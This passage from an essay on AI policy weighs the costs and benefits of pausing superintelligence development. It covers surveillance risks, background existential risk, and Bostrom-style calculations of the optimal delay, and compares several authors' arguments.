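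Governments sometimes misuse powers they acquire in an emergency. After the attacks of September 2001, the US National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned the extent of the programme only in 2013, and Congress ended it in 2015. Officials enforcing an AI pause would track chips and former researchers, and a government could use the same tools against critics or business rivals.

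That danger would grow with time, because inspectors would have to watch more people and more ordinary computers as algorithms improved. So Belrose's fear is much more plausible for a fifty-year pause than for a five-year one.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) distinguishes pauses by who imposes them. A leading company can pause without new authority, but its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A national moratorium might exempt the military, and that exemption could move research into secret programmes and make it easier for a leader to seize power. A verified international ban could close that loophole, but it is more likely to become permanent or lead to a global police state.

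A legislature could make even good rules worse. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra says that professional politicians would take over any plan researchers had prepared, and optimistically estimates a 50% chance of good regulation after an incident. The supporter of a pause replies that politicians would do even more damage if nobody had prepared a plan. This seems right if an incident is likely to lead to regulation anyway, which antra also expects.

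Forgoing a pause could also concentrate power. Quintin Pope, whose view Alexander summarises, thinks AI does this by default, because it lets rulers and companies turn money directly into intelligence and serves them more loyally than people do. A company or government that won an AI race could end up with more power than any inspectorate would have.

### Is a future without stronger AI dangerous?

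In 2023, Alexander's larger worry was what would happen if superintelligence never came. He saw a more than 50% chance that within a century "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela", but only about a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world. He thought engineered diseases were the most likely cause of death, while the causes of decline included economic stagnation, rising authoritarianism and falling birth rates. He expected technology to solve the slower problems before they became critical, and worried about banning the technologies that could solve them.

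Jeffrey Heninger, who studies how societies have resisted tempting technologies, replied with the history of American nuclear power. After 1978, the United States completed no newly started reactor until 2023, because regulation made new reactors too expensive. The rest of the economy kept growing, and American output per person has roughly doubled since 1978. Someone who had learned in 1978 that this halt was coming might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state, since nuclear energy was supposed to be the power of the future. Heninger thinks AI could stall in the same undramatic way that nuclear power did.

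He accepts that the dangers Alexander describes are real but does not think they create anything close to a 50% chance of death or dystopia within a century. Societies can work on disease, growth and freedom without superintelligence. He adds that people in the San Francisco Bay Area probably overrate AI compared with other emerging technologies, much as people in Detroit in 1950 would have overrated cars.

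The nuclear example shows that a society can lose a promising technology and carry on, but air pollution from the coal power stations used instead killed a great many people. The example also doesn't help us estimate how likely engineered pandemics are. Heninger's argument is therefore stronger against the idea that stopping AI must cause a collapse than against Alexander's fear of dangers that already exist. Heninger also says that most of his examples concern pauses of about fifty years, and that there is much less evidence about pauses of a thousand years.

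Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue for Alexander's side more formally in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Once a dangerous technology exists, standing still isn't safe, because the risk adds up over time. Further progress can supply defences, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. In a 2024 version, they conclude that speeding up technology across the board usually lowers the total risk, except when the acceleration itself adds enough danger. A race to superintelligence could well be such a case.

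Alexander's estimate was compatible with supporting a pause instead of racing. In the same essay, he wrote that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much risk of social collapse. By November 2026, his first choice was a global pause lasting decades, which suggests that he had become more worried about AI or less worried about waiting.

### How far must AI risk fall to justify waiting?

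If the yearly chance of a catastrophe from causes other than stronger AI stays at r, the chance of at least one over n years is:

B = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Alexander's 50% per century works out at about 0.7% a year.

| Yearly background risk | Over 5 years | Over 20 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 9.5% |
| 0.7% | 3.4% | 13% | 50% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 63% |

For comparison, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity faced a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, including a one-in-ten chance from AI. That leaves about one in fifteen for all other causes, or about 0.07% a year. Ord counted only disasters that would permanently destroy humanity's prospects, while Alexander's figure includes decline from which countries might recover.

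Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a risk p₀, that waiting would lower this to p₁, and that superintelligence, if it went well, would end the background dangers. Waiting then improves the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe if:

(1 − B)(1 − p₁) > 1 − p₀

With Alexander's 20% as the risk of building now, AI risk would have to fall below these levels:

| Yearly background risk | 5-year pause | 20-year pause | 100-year pause |
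|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.6% | 18.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.7% | 17.2% | 8.1% | Impossible |
| 1% | 15.9% | 2.2% | Impossible |

A five-year pause passes this test fairly easily if safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. The risk would fall from 20% to about 12%, below every figure in that column. After twenty years it would be 2.4%, low enough to justify a pause of that length except at the highest background risk. If research cut the risk by only a hundredth each year, the risk would still be 19% after five years, and a five-year pause would be worthwhile only at the lowest background risk.

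"Impossible" means that even perfectly safe AI at the end would not make up for the background risk during the pause. If the AI risk is 20%, the longest pause that could be justified is 32 years at Alexander's background rate and about 220 years at a rate of 0.1% a year. Matolcsi's hundred-year pause could be justified only if background risk averaged less than about 0.22% a year. Many supporters of a pause think the risk of building AI now is well above 20%, which could justify a longer pause.

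We can't tell from these totals when a pause should end. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder compares background risk with the risk of launching advanced AI. The best time to launch is when waiting another year would raise the chance of surviving the launch by no greater a percentage than that year's background risk. A hundred-year pause could therefore be better than launching today but much worse than a thirty-year pause, if researchers made most of their progress early.

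The calculation also assumes that superintelligence would remove the other dangers. If it would not, people would face those dangers whether they waited or not, and waiting would add much less risk. The yearly risk is also unlikely to stay constant. Cheaper biotechnology could raise it, and friendlier governments could lower it. A pause could also change it in either direction. For example, a government that provoked a crisis over a suspected breakout might lose most of the safety it had gained over five years in a single year.

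### What does delay cost people alive today?

Bostrom counts a different cost. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure nearly all the diseases that kill them. His paper considers only people now alive, who he assumes have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, they would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching at once then gives them a longer expected life than never launching, provided the risk of death is below about 97%:

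(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

That figure depends mostly on the 1,400-year assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The choice between now and never is artificial, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research steadily lowers the risk. The best delay, in years, is:

t = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching now, and s is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch immediately.

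| Yearly cut in AI risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a highly capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. Under that assumption, the best pause often lasts from a few months to a little over a year. He advises moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing before deploying it widely. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gan's result that a pause should start early, because Gan assumes that the dangerous models stay in use during the pause, while Bostrom would keep them out of general use.

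One simplification makes Bostrom's delays too short. He assumes that people have a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would kill about 12% within five years. At 170,000 deaths a day, the real rate is about 0.75% a year, and fewer than 4% will die in that time, because most people alive today are not yet old. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, using a death rate close to the real one lengthens the best delay under his formula from eight months to about ten years. (This rough calculation is not Bostrom's.) His more elaborate versions, which give less weight to distant years and assume that life would be better after superintelligence, would give different answers, but the same simplification affects them.

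In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom rejects the paper's whole approach. He objects that it leaves out future generations, ignores what most people would choose, and does not mention consent. He thinks few people would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying soon in exchange for a thousand-year life. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

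The case for delay depends most on how much weight future generations get. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* describes the usual argument, in which earlier deaths among people now alive count for very little next to the loss of everyone who might live later. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives those later people no weight. A commenter on the forum version objected that, by the same reasoning, every past generation should have risked its descendants for a slim chance of immortality. In the same discussion, Bostrom said he would not argue that concern for existing people alone is the correct view, only that it may be part of the correct view.

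Even on that narrow view, medical progress during a pause would change the answer. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. They could then wait fifty years at about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years today. Existing AI could help find treatments that slow aging, but clinical trials would still take years, and patients who are already old or seriously ill might not live to benefit.
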